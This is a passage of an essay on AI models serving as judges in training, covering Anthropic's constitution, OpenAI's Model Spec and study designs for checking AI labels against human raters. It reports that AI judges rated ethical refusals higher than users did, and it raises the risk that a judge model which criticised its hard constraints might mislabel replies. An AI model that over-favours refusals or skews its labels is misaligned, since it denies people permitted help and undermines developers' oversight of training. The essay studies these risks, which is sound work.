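Both companies now describe a written document as the standard for their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced a list of principles with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example replies and rankings of possible replies, that can help train later versions. In terms of the earlier table, the judging model's reading of the constitution determines the reward for those rankings.

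People still write much of a model's constitution, but not all of it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits "several Claude models" as co-authors, and Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. A model doesn't necessarily accept everything in its constitution. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model was the first to criticise the rule that it must obey certain hard constraints even if it considers them unethical. This criticism doesn't show that the model would break the rule or mislabel replies, but a developer who uses such a model as a judge would have good reason to check its labels where that rule applies.

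Human raters are still involved. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two of its 2026 models, has a section on crowd workers. The company doesn't say in its announcement of the constitution how much of the training signal comes from people and how much from Claude.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it wrote mainly for people to read. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the document will still be needed as models become more capable, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on questions of ethics. A model told only to "be helpful and safe" would settle those questions itself, and nobody could debate its answers in advance. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the document, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

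OpenAI consults the public on its Model Spec but decides for itself which changes to make. In 2025, it compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It adopted some of the changes they suggested, postponed others, and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Coyne describes a stronger arrangement, called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and an AI judge applies them. The public would then decide what the model is aligned to without labelling any replies. The one such attempt that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find included only people from the United States.

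OpenAI also uses AI to check the results, testing its models against the Model Spec with a grader model. Researchers wrote the test prompts and marking notes with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. People therefore oversee the questions more than each verdict. If the grader and the training judge favour the same kind of answer to the patient's question, reviewing the prompt won't reveal it.

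It is broadly true that people at both companies still write the principles and check the results, but AI models now take part in both jobs. Whether the alignment target has changed depends on how those models apply the principles in cases the text doesn't settle.

### Asking people about the disputed cases

The most direct test is to collect new human comparisons on the pairs where the AI judge and human raters disagree. Suppose two developers train the same starting model, one on human labels and the other on AI labels. People find the two models' replies equally good on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% they prefer the reply from the model trained on human labels 80% of the time. That model's overall win rate would be only 51.5%, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 8,700 comparisons. Testing only the disputed prompts would require about 20.

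The comparisons have to be new because some disagreements are only human mistakes or close calls. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first reply in every pair, and the AI judge always picks it. If one person labels each pair, the labels will contradict the judge in 30% of pairs, but 70% of new raters shown those same pairs will side with the judge. In the patient example, most new raters would choose the candid reply, as most of the original raters did, which would be evidence of a real difference between the judge and the people.

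The choice of prompts also affects whether replacing human labels changes a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two standard preference datasets, one with human labels and one with AI labels. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies took nearly the same position on questions of value, so a developer could replace every label in such a dataset without much effect on the model's values. This weakens the claim that human labels have been an important source of values in practice. It also means experiments with these datasets can't show that AI labels are a safe replacement.

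*JudgeProfile* (2026) comes closest to the right design. It compared 21 AI judges, picked 21 cases on which they disagreed, added two controls, and had seven people rate the replies. The sample is small, and choosing cases by disagreement among AI judges can miss biases the judges share. For example, GPT-4o and Llama 3 both rated ethical refusals much higher than users did, so a search for cases where those two models disagreed could have missed this bias. A developer needs some human labels from the start to find the cases where the AI judges all agree with each other but people disagree with them.

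Finding those cases would also help with training. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels, then directs human effort to the examples the AI probably labelled wrongly. The new human labels could also improve the correction from Xia and colleagues, which works best when the human sample covers the judge's biases.

A developer should choose raters according to why their judgement counts. To find out whether a vague answer harms patients, the developer should ask oncology nurses and people who have had cancer. If the raters are there to represent the public, they should be a representative sample, and the developer should report how they split as well as which answer won. If the model is meant to follow the company's own policy, the people who wrote that policy can judge the disputed pairs, and a few hundred pairs would take them a day or two.
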